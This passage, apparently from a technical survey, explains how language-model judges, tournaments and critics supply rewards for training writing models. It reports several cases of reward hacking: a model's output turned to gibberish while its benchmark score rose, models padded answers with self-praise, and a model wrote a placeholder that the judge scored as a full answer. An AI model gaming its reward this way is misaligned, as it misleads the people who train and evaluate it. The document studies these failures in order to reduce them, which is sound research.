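Models released since those first tests have not clearly done better. Chen and colleagues tried eight judge set-ups on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's score by about 5 points and made almost no difference to the others.

They also counted how often swapping the order of the drafts reversed the judge's verdict. When this happens, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on those pairs. If $a$ is the judge's overall accuracy and $f$ is the share of pairs with reversed verdicts, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is $(a-f/2)/(1-f)$, assuming it always gave a valid answer. The last column below applies this formula.

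| Judge | Overall accuracy | Verdicts reversed | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall scores for opposite reasons. Kimi usually makes the same choice in both orders, but the raters often disagree with it. DeepSeek's choice changes with the order in most pairs, but when it doesn't, the raters agree with it 72% of the time. That figure has a margin of about 9 points because it covers only about 100 pairs, which are probably the easier ones. Even so, a developer could use such a judge by asking it about each pair in both orders and counting the pair as a tie if its choice changes.

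Developers have released stronger models since then, and these may judge better. But more training does not always help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested language models at successive stages of training by asking which of two stories was more creative. Both base models, which had only learned to predict text, passed a basic competence check, but every later version failed it. When given scrambled text, some later versions kept choosing the text in the same position.

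### A test plan

High accuracy does not guarantee good training. In one case, training with the less accurate scorer produced the better writer. Testing a scorer still takes far fewer resources than a failed training run, and the test should resemble the job the scorer will do.

- **Use fresh drafts.** The writing model that is about to be trained should write several drafts for requests that the scorer has never seen. At least three readers then compare each pair without seeing the scores. Some pairs should contain two high-scoring drafts, since training will push the model towards drafts like these.
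- **Match the lengths.** The longer draft should win half of the pairs. Accuracy when the longer draft wins and accuracy when the shorter one wins should be reported separately, because a scorer that only measures length gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second.
- **Swap the order.** A judge that compares drafts should see every pair both ways round, with reversals counted as ties and their share reported.
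- **Separate the genres.** About 400 pairs in each genre give a margin of 5 points.
- **Add pairs with a known answer.** A story should beat a scrambled copy of itself, and a correct explanation of the Moon's phases should beat Draft B.
- **Measure the readers' agreement on the same pairs.** A score of 65% is poor if the ceiling is 90%, and about as good as possible if it is 66%.

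## Turning comparisons into rewards during training

Scoring is harder during training than on a test set, because the scorer must distinguish between several drafts that the same model wrote for the same request, and these are usually much more alike than two stories from Reddit. The result also depends on how the training program converts verdicts into rewards.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

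The usual starting point is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024. It rewards a draft for being better than the model's other attempts at the same request. The model writes $G$ drafts, the scorer gives them rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and the program calculates an advantage for each draft:

$$
A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}
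$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward compares each response with the model's current average on that request. This suits Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero point can differ from one request to another. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, puts all requests on the same scale. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO avoids that extra computation by using the group's mean instead.

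The program then adjusts the model's weights to increase the following quantity for each word, averaged over all the words and drafts:

$$
\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)
$$

Here $\rho$ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the draft, and "clip" keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a word in a good draft increases the quantity only until the word is 20% more probable than it was when the model wrote the draft. The full objective also subtracts the KL penalty. Every word in a draft has the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the probability of a whole story, even if its opening is good and its ending is bad.

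### When the scores bunch together

Suppose a judge scores eight explanations of the Moon's phases between 0 and 1, and all eight are quite good.

| Score | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −1.69 | −1.01 | −0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 1.69 |

The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. Eight scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would produce the same advantages, although the differences between them are ten times as large.

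Suppose the judge rescores the sixth draft 0.02 lower, as could easily happen. In the narrow group, the draft's advantage changes from 0.34 to −0.25, so training now makes it less probable. In the wide group, the same drop changes the advantage from 0.34 to 0.28.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this problem discriminative collapse in *ArenaRL*. As a model improves, its drafts become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time may give them all between 0.8 and 0.9. For one request, they had the judge score each draft repeatedly, and the scores for a single draft varied about as much as the scores of different drafts.

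Within a group, the division magnifies existing noise and real differences by the same factor. But it gives a group whose ranking is mostly chance as much influence on training as a group with clear winners and losers. This makes it appealing to show the judge two drafts side by side, where a small difference may be easier to see.

### Ways of comparing eight drafts

Jia and colleagues replaced GRPO's formula with bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO) to train their writing models. The program picks one of the group's drafts at random as the reference, and the judge compares every other draft with it. A draft that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1; otherwise it gets −1. With eight drafts, this takes seven comparisons.

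The reward is noisy for any single group, because a good draft gets −1 if the reference happens to be better. This noise averages out over many groups. If the judge is consistent, the third-best of eight drafts beats five of the seven possible references, so its average reward is $5/7-2/7\approx 0.43$.

BRPO does not subtract the group's mean, so a very weak reference would give nearly every draft +1 and training would reinforce them all. Jia and colleagues therefore skip a request if

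$$
\frac{\left|\sum_i R_i\right|}{G}>0.6
$$

The rule skips a group of 16 when 13 or more drafts have the same reward. This is fairly wasteful, because even if a judge ranked all 16 drafts perfectly, about four in ten randomly chosen references would be close enough to the top or bottom of the ranking to trigger the rule.

The researchers had considered using the best draft from an earlier round as the reference, but the writing model soon outgrows it.

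In an **all-pairs** scheme, the judge compares every draft with every other, and a draft's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Eight drafts make $8\times 7/2=28$ pairs, and showing each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias takes 56 calls to the judge. The number of calls grows roughly with the square of the group size, so 16 drafts make 120 pairs and need 240 calls.

One draft in the group serves as a fixed anchor, and the judge compares each of the others with it. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model writes the anchor by choosing the most probable word at every step and writes the other seven drafts with some randomness. The judge scores both texts in each of the seven comparisons, and the program ranks the drafts by those scores. Because the method never compares two of the other drafts directly, it is better at separating good drafts from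 poor ones than at ordering the good ones.

**A seeded knockout.** ArenaRL uses the anchor comparisons only to decide who plays whom.

1. Seven comparisons with the anchor give a provisional ranking.
2. The program arranges a knockout tournament in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, so that the best drafts don't eliminate each other early.
3. Four matches, then two, then a final produce a winner.
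4. Drafts rank by how far they got. Those that went out in the same round rank by their average scores so far.

The reward is $1-\text{rank}/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of drafts and the winner has rank 0. For eight drafts, the rewards are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. GRPO's formula converts them into advantages. The procedure takes 14 comparisons, and ArenaRL runs each one in both orders, which makes 28 calls.

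The researchers compared these schemes on travel planning, using groups of eight. Model judges preferred the trained model's plan to a reference plan 27.8% of the time with the anchor alone, 32.5% with the seeded knockout, and 32.9% with all pairs. A tournament that paired drafts randomly and eliminated each only after two losses used as many comparisons as the seeded knockout and had a win rate of 30.2%.

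**Repeated tournaments.** *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the seeding and runs several tournaments with new random pairings. A draft earns a point for every match it wins, and the program rescales each group's totals to run from 0 to 1. A single tournament takes seven judge calls and is quite unreliable. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best draft meets the best one before the final in three of seven cases. Half the drafts also lose their first match and finish with no points, however good they are. Running three tournaments takes 21 calls and removes much of this unreliability. In another version, the judge picks the best two from each group of four, which takes only three calls per tournament.

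*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method that ranks new drafts against earlier answers. For each request, it stores some answers in order from worst to best, initially four from a public collection of ranked answers. The judge reads each new draft together with the stored answers and places it in that order. If two or more new drafts land in the same place, the judge ranks them against each other in one more call. Eight drafts therefore take between 8 and 12 calls.

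The scale of stored answers changes during training. A new draft can join if it ranks above the best stored answer or below the worst. When many drafts rank between the same two neighboring answers, a middling one of those drafts can join too. Any stored answer other than the best or worst drops out after three passes through the training requests if no new draft has ranked next to it.

| Method, for eight drafts | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders | Reward before any further scaling |
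|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | – | The score |
| Random reference (BRPO) | 7 | 14 | +1 or −1 |
| Fixed anchor | 7 | 14 | Based on rank |
| RankBuffer | 8–12 | – | Based on rank |
| Seeded knockout (ArenaRL) | 14 | 28 | Based on rank |
| Three tournaments of pairs | 21 | 42 | Points |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | Share of wins |

The number of judge calls is only a rough guide to how much time and computation a method needs. RankBuffer made 17% more calls than separate scoring in its developers' experiment, but its judge had to read the stored answers every time and processed about three and a half times as much text. Yang and colleagues report that one pass through their training data took 11.5 hours on average with separate scores and 59.7 hours with a single tournament, although the tournament needed one fewer call per request. Some of the difference may be because each round of a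 tournament has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### Ranking also magnifies small differences

Rewards based on rank have the same spread in every group. With eight drafts, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, whether the drafts vary widely in quality or differ by one comma. If the drafts are practically identical, their order is mostly chance, but training still treats the top one as a clear success and the bottom one as a clear failure.

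So ranking helps only to the extent that the judge makes fewer errors comparing drafts than marking them separately. There is some evidence that fine distinctions contain useful information. When *RankBuffer* left out the final ranking within each gap and gave those drafts the same average rank, the trained model's score on WritingBench, a public writing test marked by a language model, fell from 67.3 to 65.9.

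A rank also discards everything else the judge noticed. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has the judge name the steps that decided each win. Training then gives those steps up to twice the advantage of the rest, with more weight on steps that decided later rounds. The method is designed for systems that search the web or plan journeys, whose work divides naturally into steps. For a story, the judge would have to pick out the decisive passages, and it might pick the wrong ones.

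### The less accurate scorer and the better writer

Jia and colleagues provide the most detailed results for writing. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B-Base with GRPO, using a preference model, and another, called Writing-Zero, with BRPO, using their generative judge. They repeated the comparison starting from a model that had already learned from worked examples of reasoning and writing, and called the version trained with the judge Writing-R1.

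The preference model predicted people's choices more accurately than the judge, which had learned from much less data. It was right on 64.7% of cultural and creative pairs, compared with 57.5% for the judge, and on 62.8% of everyday messages and posts, compared with 54.8%. But models trained with the judge wrote better on the researchers' own test of 211 requests.

| Starting model | Training | Own test | WritingBench |
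|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model | Preference model, GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model | Judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model | Preference model, GRPO | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model | Judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 3.93 | 8.68 |

Having the judge vote twice on each comparison raised Writing-Zero's results only slightly, to 3.86 and 8.35.

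WritingBench ranked the models in the opposite order, so choosing by that public test alone would have meant picking the worse one. The highest score, 8.87, went to a model whose answers, according to Jia and colleagues, had turned into largely unreadable gibberish early in training. They think reward hacking inflated its score.

The texts also differed in how much self-praise they contained, of the kind seen in Draft C of the Moon example. Explanations of how well the answer met the request took up 22% of the average text from the base model trained with the preference model (417 out of a length of 1,872). The share was 4% for Writing-Zero (58 out of 1,292) and 10% for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning (125 out of 1,251). These measurements are good evidence that Writing-Zero avoided two familiar ways of exploiting a scorer, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion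 of the writing.

The marks on the researchers' own test are weaker evidence because they come from another preference model, built by the same team as the scorers and the writing models. The team trained this model on comparisons between earlier answers to the same 211 requests. It reports that the model's marks correlate strongly with human judgements, but the model could still be wrong about the new answers.

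Human evaluators compared some of the models on 166 requests. They judged Writing-R1 better than its preference-model counterpart on 28, the same on 120 and worse on 18. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The difference was much clearer against the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning, with Writing-R1 judged better on 47 requests, the same on 106 and worse on 13. Evaluators could therefore see that reinforcement learning had helped, but it remains uncertain whether the judge worked better than the preference model for Writing-R1. The gap between those two methods on the researchers' test was also much smaller for Writing-R1, at 0.24 points, than for Writing-Zero, at 1.01.

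These experiments changed both the scorer and the way of calculating rewards, so we can't tell whether the written assessments or BRPO made the difference. Separating the two would require a run in which a preference model supplies the +1 and −1 by checking whether a draft scores higher than a random reference.

Either could explain how a less accurate scorer trains a better writer. Test-set accuracy is measured on ordinary pairs of texts, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the writer toward whatever the scorer overrates. If a preference model adds points for every extra line of self-praise, a writing model can keep raising its score by adding more. BRPO's reward never exceeds +1, however one-sided the comparison, and a judge that has to write down its reasons may be less influenced by self-praise. Voting eight times corrected few of this judge's mistakes, so the main explanation can't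 be that random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of groups.

### Tournament results on writing and long reports

The ArenaRL paper tests its method on writing with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model first learned from 10,000 examples, then trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 other requests, writing 16 drafts for each. Language models scored the results on three public tests. The average score was 80.3 with ArenaRL, 73.6 with GRPO, which scored each draft separately, and 72.2 before reinforcement learning. On literature and the arts, ArenaRL scored 75.0 and GRPO 66.8.

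Both scored 79.1 on open-ended questions, the part of the tests closest to explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge limits its answers there. That seems right, since a tournament between eight explanations can't add a fact that none of them contains.

Yang and colleagues trained a model to search the web and write research reports. They tested it on Deep Research Bench, where a language model marks the reports for readability, depth of insight and other qualities. After two passes through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.1 and comparing all pairs scored 50.6. GRPO scored 32.1, the same as the model before training, when the judge gave each report a single mark, and 41.2 when the judge marked each item of a rubric.

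They describe the gain as 4.52 points over the strongest alternative, which appears to refer to all pairs. GDPO, which rescales each rubric item separately before adding them up, did slightly better than all pairs at 50.7, so the actual lead was 4.38. More importantly, 55.1 is the best score from ten tournament settings, each trained once. The scores went as low as 46.0 and averaged 51.8, only about a point above all pairs and GDPO. They also seem to vary erratically across settings. With tournaments of pairs, three repeats ranked first after one pass through the data and last after two. The researchers think different settings suit different stages of training, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

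*RankBuffer* made a more even comparison, training the same model for the same number of steps with the same judge. It trained on general requests, but one of its four tests was WritingBench.

| Source of the reward | WritingBench | Calls per group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 62.5 | – |
| Seven fixed answers | 64.8 | 54.7 |
| Separate scores, GRPO | 65.4 | 7.8 |
| RankBuffer | 67.3 | 9.2 |
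| ArenaRL | 67.5 | 25.3 |
| Three tournaments of pairs | 68.2 | 21.0 |
| All pairs | 68.8 | 25.8 |

Call counts are averages over 4,000 groups and exclude failed calls. All pairs did best on writing, and RankBuffer achieved about half of that gain over separate scores with about a third as many calls. Comparing each draft with seven fixed answers took the most calls and did no better than separate scores. Once a model can beat all seven, every draft earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the comparisons. This supports Jia and colleagues' decision to draw the reference from the current group.

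The same language model judged outputs during training and graded all four tests. Yang and colleagues also used one model for both. A writing model that had learned to exploit such a judge would score well on the tests too, so these results mainly show how well each method trains a model to get high scores from its judge.

### Evidence that comparison can speed up reward hacking

Researchers need a task with known answers to tell whether a model has improved or only learned to please the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They kept the correct answers out of the reward and used them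 only to measure progress.

Normally, the judge read one solution and voted several times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In one variant, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which got a reward of 1 while the other got 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster in this variant, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would stop the judge from accepting a wrong one. Comparison trained the model more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but those preferences depended on things other than correctness.

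This preliminary experiment had no held-out problems, and Kenton and colleagues did not examine in detail what the model had learned to do. But they used the same judge and the same number of judgements in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of showing two solutions more cleanly than the Writing-Zero experiments do.

Part of the explanation may be that a mathematical solution can be judged right or wrong on its own, and comparing two solutions discards that information. Suppose 70% of a model's solutions are correct. If two attempts at a problem were independent, both would be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so correctness could not decide the winner in 58% of pairs. The real share would be higher because problems vary in difficulty, so two attempts at the same one tend to succeed or fail together. A judge that has to pick a winner in these pairs will go by layout,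 confidence or length, and the model learns from those choices. A good judge that reads one solution at a time can give both solutions full marks if they are correct and no marks if they are wrong.

A story has no correct answer to check it against, and differences in style are part of what the judge should reward. An explanation has to be judged on both its facts and its style. If two drafts wrongly attribute the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, a comparison rewards the more vivid one, while a separate check of the facts would reject both. It would therefore make sense to check the facts in each draft separately and use comparisons only for clarity and style.

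The findings also conflict less than they seem to. Writing-Zero resisted reward hacking better than a model trained on a different scorer, but this doesn't show that the same judge would have been easier to exploit if it had scored one text at a time. Model judges gave the tournament methods their high marks, and a method that trains efficiently towards a judge's preferences would get such marks whether or not the writing improved. To settle the question for writing, someone would have to train two models with the same judge, one on separate scores and one on comparisons, and have people read drafts from several stages of each run.

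### What a relative reward cannot show

When rewards are based on rank, their average is the same in every group, so it can't rise during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a rise can be a sign that something is changing. ArenaRL's average is always 0.5, whether the eight drafts are all poor or all excellent. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that their reward curve can't show when training has converged, and they use it only to check that the calculation is working normally.

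Comparing drafts only with each other also hides faults that spread through the whole group. Suppose a judge slightly favours explanations that end with a claim to be clear and engaging. At first, one draft in eight includes this claim. Such drafts win more often than they should, so training makes the claim more common until all eight drafts include it. The average reward has not changed, and the claim no longer affects which draft wins, so the comparisons do not train the model to drop it. Likewise, if all eight drafts give the wrong cause for the Moon's phases, one of them still ranks first.

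Comparing drafts from different stages of training avoids part of this problem. Kenton and colleagues did something similar in their main experiments, where two players compete and the win rate can stay level while both improve. They matched saved versions of each player against earlier and later versions of its opponent, and could see roughly when each player had stopped improving.

RankBuffer's stored answers provide a similar record as a by-product. Drafts by the model that the judge had placed above every previously stored answer made up 71% of the answers in the top tenth of the scale after the first pass through the training requests, and 82% after the fourth. The judge was apparently placing the model's drafts higher as training went on, which ranks within a group could not have shown. But the model was being trained to score well with that same judge, so the record doesn't show whether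 its writing improved or its drafts exploited the judge's errors.

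## Adding a critic that argues before the judge scores

A judge can miss a fault in one draft or in a whole group of them. One remedy is to have another model, the critic, look for faults first. The critic writes an argument about the draft, and the judge reads both before giving a verdict. The critics described here work from instructions or from examples of human criticism, and reinforcement learning does not change them while the writing model trains.

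### Draft B with and without a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compare three basic arrangements: the judge reads an answer alone, with a defence by the model that wrote it (called consultancy), or with comments from an independent critic. An invented example shows how the judge might treat Draft B, the vivid explanation that attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, under each arrangement.

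Draft B is lively and confident, so a judge working alone may give it a high score if it mainly assesses clarity and charm. The judge will fail the draft if it has the correct explanation of what causes the phases and checks the text against it.

In consultancy, the writing model adds that the curtain gives a child something to picture and that the Earth's round shadow explains the crescent's curved edge. The first point is fair, but the second is false. The judge now has more reasons to accept Draft B and no new reason to doubt it.

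An independent critic might write that the Earth's shadow can't be falling on a half Moon, because the shadow always points away from the Sun and a half Moon is often up in the afternoon at the same time as the Sun. The judge then only has to work out whether a shadow can reach something that lies in a different direction, without having to remember the right explanation.

The remark helps only if the judge does that work. A judge that simply sides with the more confident party gains nothing, because a mistaken critic could object just as confidently that Draft A fails to mention the shadow.

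### Early critics of summaries and code

Researchers first built critics like these to help human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's models to imitate human-written criticisms of short summaries. One criticism was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game.

People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they could read the model's criticisms. In summaries written to be misleading, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. The second result is more convincing, because a longer list of flaws may include trivial ones, which don't make an evaluator's overall verdict more accurate.

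The model had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one. Saunders and colleagues therefore also trained it to answer two yes-or-no questions: does this summary contain a flaw, and is this criticism valid and helpful? They turned the answers into scores with

$$
\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}
$$

The first score can determine whether to ask for a criticism, and the second whether to keep it. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but their criticisms showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad, so a model may detect that a text is flawed but fail to identify the flaw.

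In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a critic for code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT helped people find errors in model-written code, but Elasky and colleagues point out that such critics can also invent problems.

### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues replaced the human evaluator with a model judge weaker than the model it was judging. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. They checked the programs with hidden tests and the puzzle answers against known correct grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no private evidence to reveal. The same model served as writer and critic, and the critic could agree with the answer.

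The table gives the share of answers that the judge got wrong, either by endorsing an incorrect one or by rejecting a correct one.

| Writer and critic | Judge | Task | Answer alone | With a defence | With one critique | With a full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
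| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The researchers' main measure was macro-F1, which stops a judge from scoring well by giving the same verdict every time. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines precision $p$, the share of those verdicts that are right, with recall $q$, the share of such answers that the judge identifies:

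$$
F_1=\frac{2pq}{p+q}
$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that marks every answer correct is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.43. Replacing the defence with a full exchange between writer and critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for the first three pairs. For the last two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to show that a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely for those two pairs.

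In the first three pairs, most of the improvement over consultancy came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong answers. These endorsements fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all problems for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Rejections of correct answers were already rare and changed little. Elasky and colleagues consider endorsing a wrong answer the more harmful error in training because it rewards bad work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

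The comparison with the judge alone is different for Opus 4.5. Without an argument to read, it endorsed a wrong answer on 16.0% of the puzzles and rejected a correct one on 21.0%. A defence reduced wrong rejections to 2.5% but raised wrong endorsements to 27.7%, the danger that Draft B's defence illustrates. A single critique reduced wrong rejections to 0.8% and raised wrong endorsements to 19.2%. So the critic helped this judge mainly by supporting correct answers that the judge would have rejected alone.

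In the first three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. For Gemini, the full exchange used about 90,000 tokens per puzzle and the single critique about 43,000. The team did not train a model on the resulting rewards, so this comparison covers only the judge's verdicts.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and that the judge must check what the critic writes.

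The first condition is stricter than it sounds. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this did not predict which pairs would benefit. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as accurate as the judge working alone, so it could add little.

The researchers tested the second condition by having Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three successful pairs, the judge had done so in at least 91% of cases with a critic present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from between 67% and 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate also fell. No person verified these reviews, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

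In one of the gpt-oss transcripts, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The program had no special case for 0, but the judge replied with a table showing one and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judges seem mostly to have adopted the verdicts of a better-informed model. A judge that checks the writer's and critic's claims still provides some protection that using the critic's verdict as the reward would not, because the writer and critic are copies of the same model and may share blind spots.

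A critic also helps more when the judge does poorly by itself. With simpler instructions for the judge, the larger Qwen pair's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Also replacing the judge with the stronger Qwen model reduced the gain to 1.9 points, which was no longer significant. The score with a critic barely changed, while the score with only a defence rose from 0.69 to 0.82. Where a better judge is available, it may therefore provide most of the critic's benefit.

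Elasky and colleagues describe their two conditions as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from five pairs. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the data can't show which one matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could also expose inconsistencies in long pieces of writing, but they didn't test any open-ended tasks.

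### Invented faults and ambiguous requests

The critics endorsed a wrong answer on 7% to 20% of problems, depending on the pair. They rejected a correct answer on less than 2% of the puzzles but on 3% to 11% of the programming problems. In one case, a critic stepped through a correct program, left out a line that changed a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. When the writer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its original account.

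Elasky and colleagues think that invented faults are rarer in puzzles because the worked examples would expose a false rule, whereas a false account of a program can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run it. Criticism of a story seems closer to the program case, because a story has no worked examples that could disprove a critic's claim that, say, the middle drags.

Unclear instructions cause a different problem. In earlier experiments with a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, the judge endorsed 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers traced much of this to flaws in the benchmark. One task called for a series of dates with both endpoints included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the hidden test was written for nine. Both sides gave ten, the judge agreed, and the test marked the answer wrong. An automated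 review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading.

Requests for writing are usually at least as vague, and a vague instruction gives only weak support to a criticism based on it. If a user asks for a "short" toast, one critic can fault 200 words as too long and another can fault 60 as too thin without either misreading the request.

### Arguments for and against a greeting

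Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. Greetings can't be scored with hidden tests, so they used a preference model, with an advocate and a critic preparing its training data.

1. A search finds similar requests and their greetings in a collection of 23,442 that users had often clicked on and copied.
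2. With these as examples, one model lists the merits of a new greeting and another lists its faults.
3. A judge weighs the two lists and gives a verdict.
4. A further model reviews the judge's reasoning and may overrule it.

This process turned 10,000 requests into 7,896 pairs of better and worse greetings. The preference model, trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. The advocate and the critic were used only before this stage, so they never read the drafts produced during it.

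The alternative was a single judge working from written principles. To improve the principles, the team had another model write poor greetings that were hard to recognise as poor, and revised the judge's instructions when it was fooled. They also corrected the judge with labelled examples. The finished judge gave each draft a reward of 1 or 0 directly.

Both systems classified 2,000 greetings, half popular with users and half unpopular. The team also tested the first system with one part removed at a time.

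| System | Accuracy | Share of good greetings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate, critic, judge and reviewer | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Without the advocate | 53.7% | 7.4% |
| Without the critic | 50.1% | 100% |
| Without the judge | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| Without the reviewer | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Single judge with principles | 85.5% | 97.7% |

Wei and colleagues take the collapse in the second and third rows as evidence that opposing arguments are the core of the system. In those rows, the verdict followed whatever the judge read. It rejected nearly everything when given only faults and accepted everything when given only merits. But this compares two arguments with one, and comparing two with none would be more useful. The closest available test is the single judge, which was only 2.1 points less accurate.

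The rewards can also be compared by their results. Human evaluators marked greetings from each trained model as acceptable or not.

| Training | Common occasions | Ordinary occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then single judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Single judge, no fine-tuning | 95.0% | 92.4% |

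The paper concludes that the single judge is the better source of rewards, and the last row has the highest scores. Without fine-tuning, training with the preference model built from arguments did not converge, so there is no matching result for it. When both methods started from the fine-tuned model, the preference model did better by 1.6 and 1.0 percentage points. These gaps are too small to show which reward is better, though the single judge is simpler to set up.

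The system with a critic depends heavily on existing texts. Both the retrieved examples and the labels in the 2,000-greeting test reflect what users clicked on and copied, so part of the 87.6% may come from recognising the style of popular greetings. The team did not report results without retrieval, which would have helped show how large that part is. Greetings normally use familiar phrases, so judging them by their resemblance to popular ones is less worrying than it would be for short stories.

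### Research ideas with a published answer

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, put an argument between models inside the training loop. Their 14-billion-parameter writing model received a research question from a recent machine-learning paper and had to propose a method. The judges could see the paper's own idea, and the reward was 1 if the model's proposal matched it in substance and 0 if not.

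The first judge was a single model, and the writing model found ways to exploit it. In one case, the writing model wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the published idea, and gave the response a score of 1.

The replacement originally had four roles: a moderator, an analyst who broke both ideas into components, a critic who attacked the analysis, and an evaluator who decided. After testing other combinations, the team dropped the moderator and the critic. In the final version, two analysts compare the ideas and challenge each other's conclusions, and then the evaluator decides. All three are copies of gpt-oss-120B.

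Seven experts labelled 177 proposed ideas as matches or not, and the team tested each design on them five times.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 78% |

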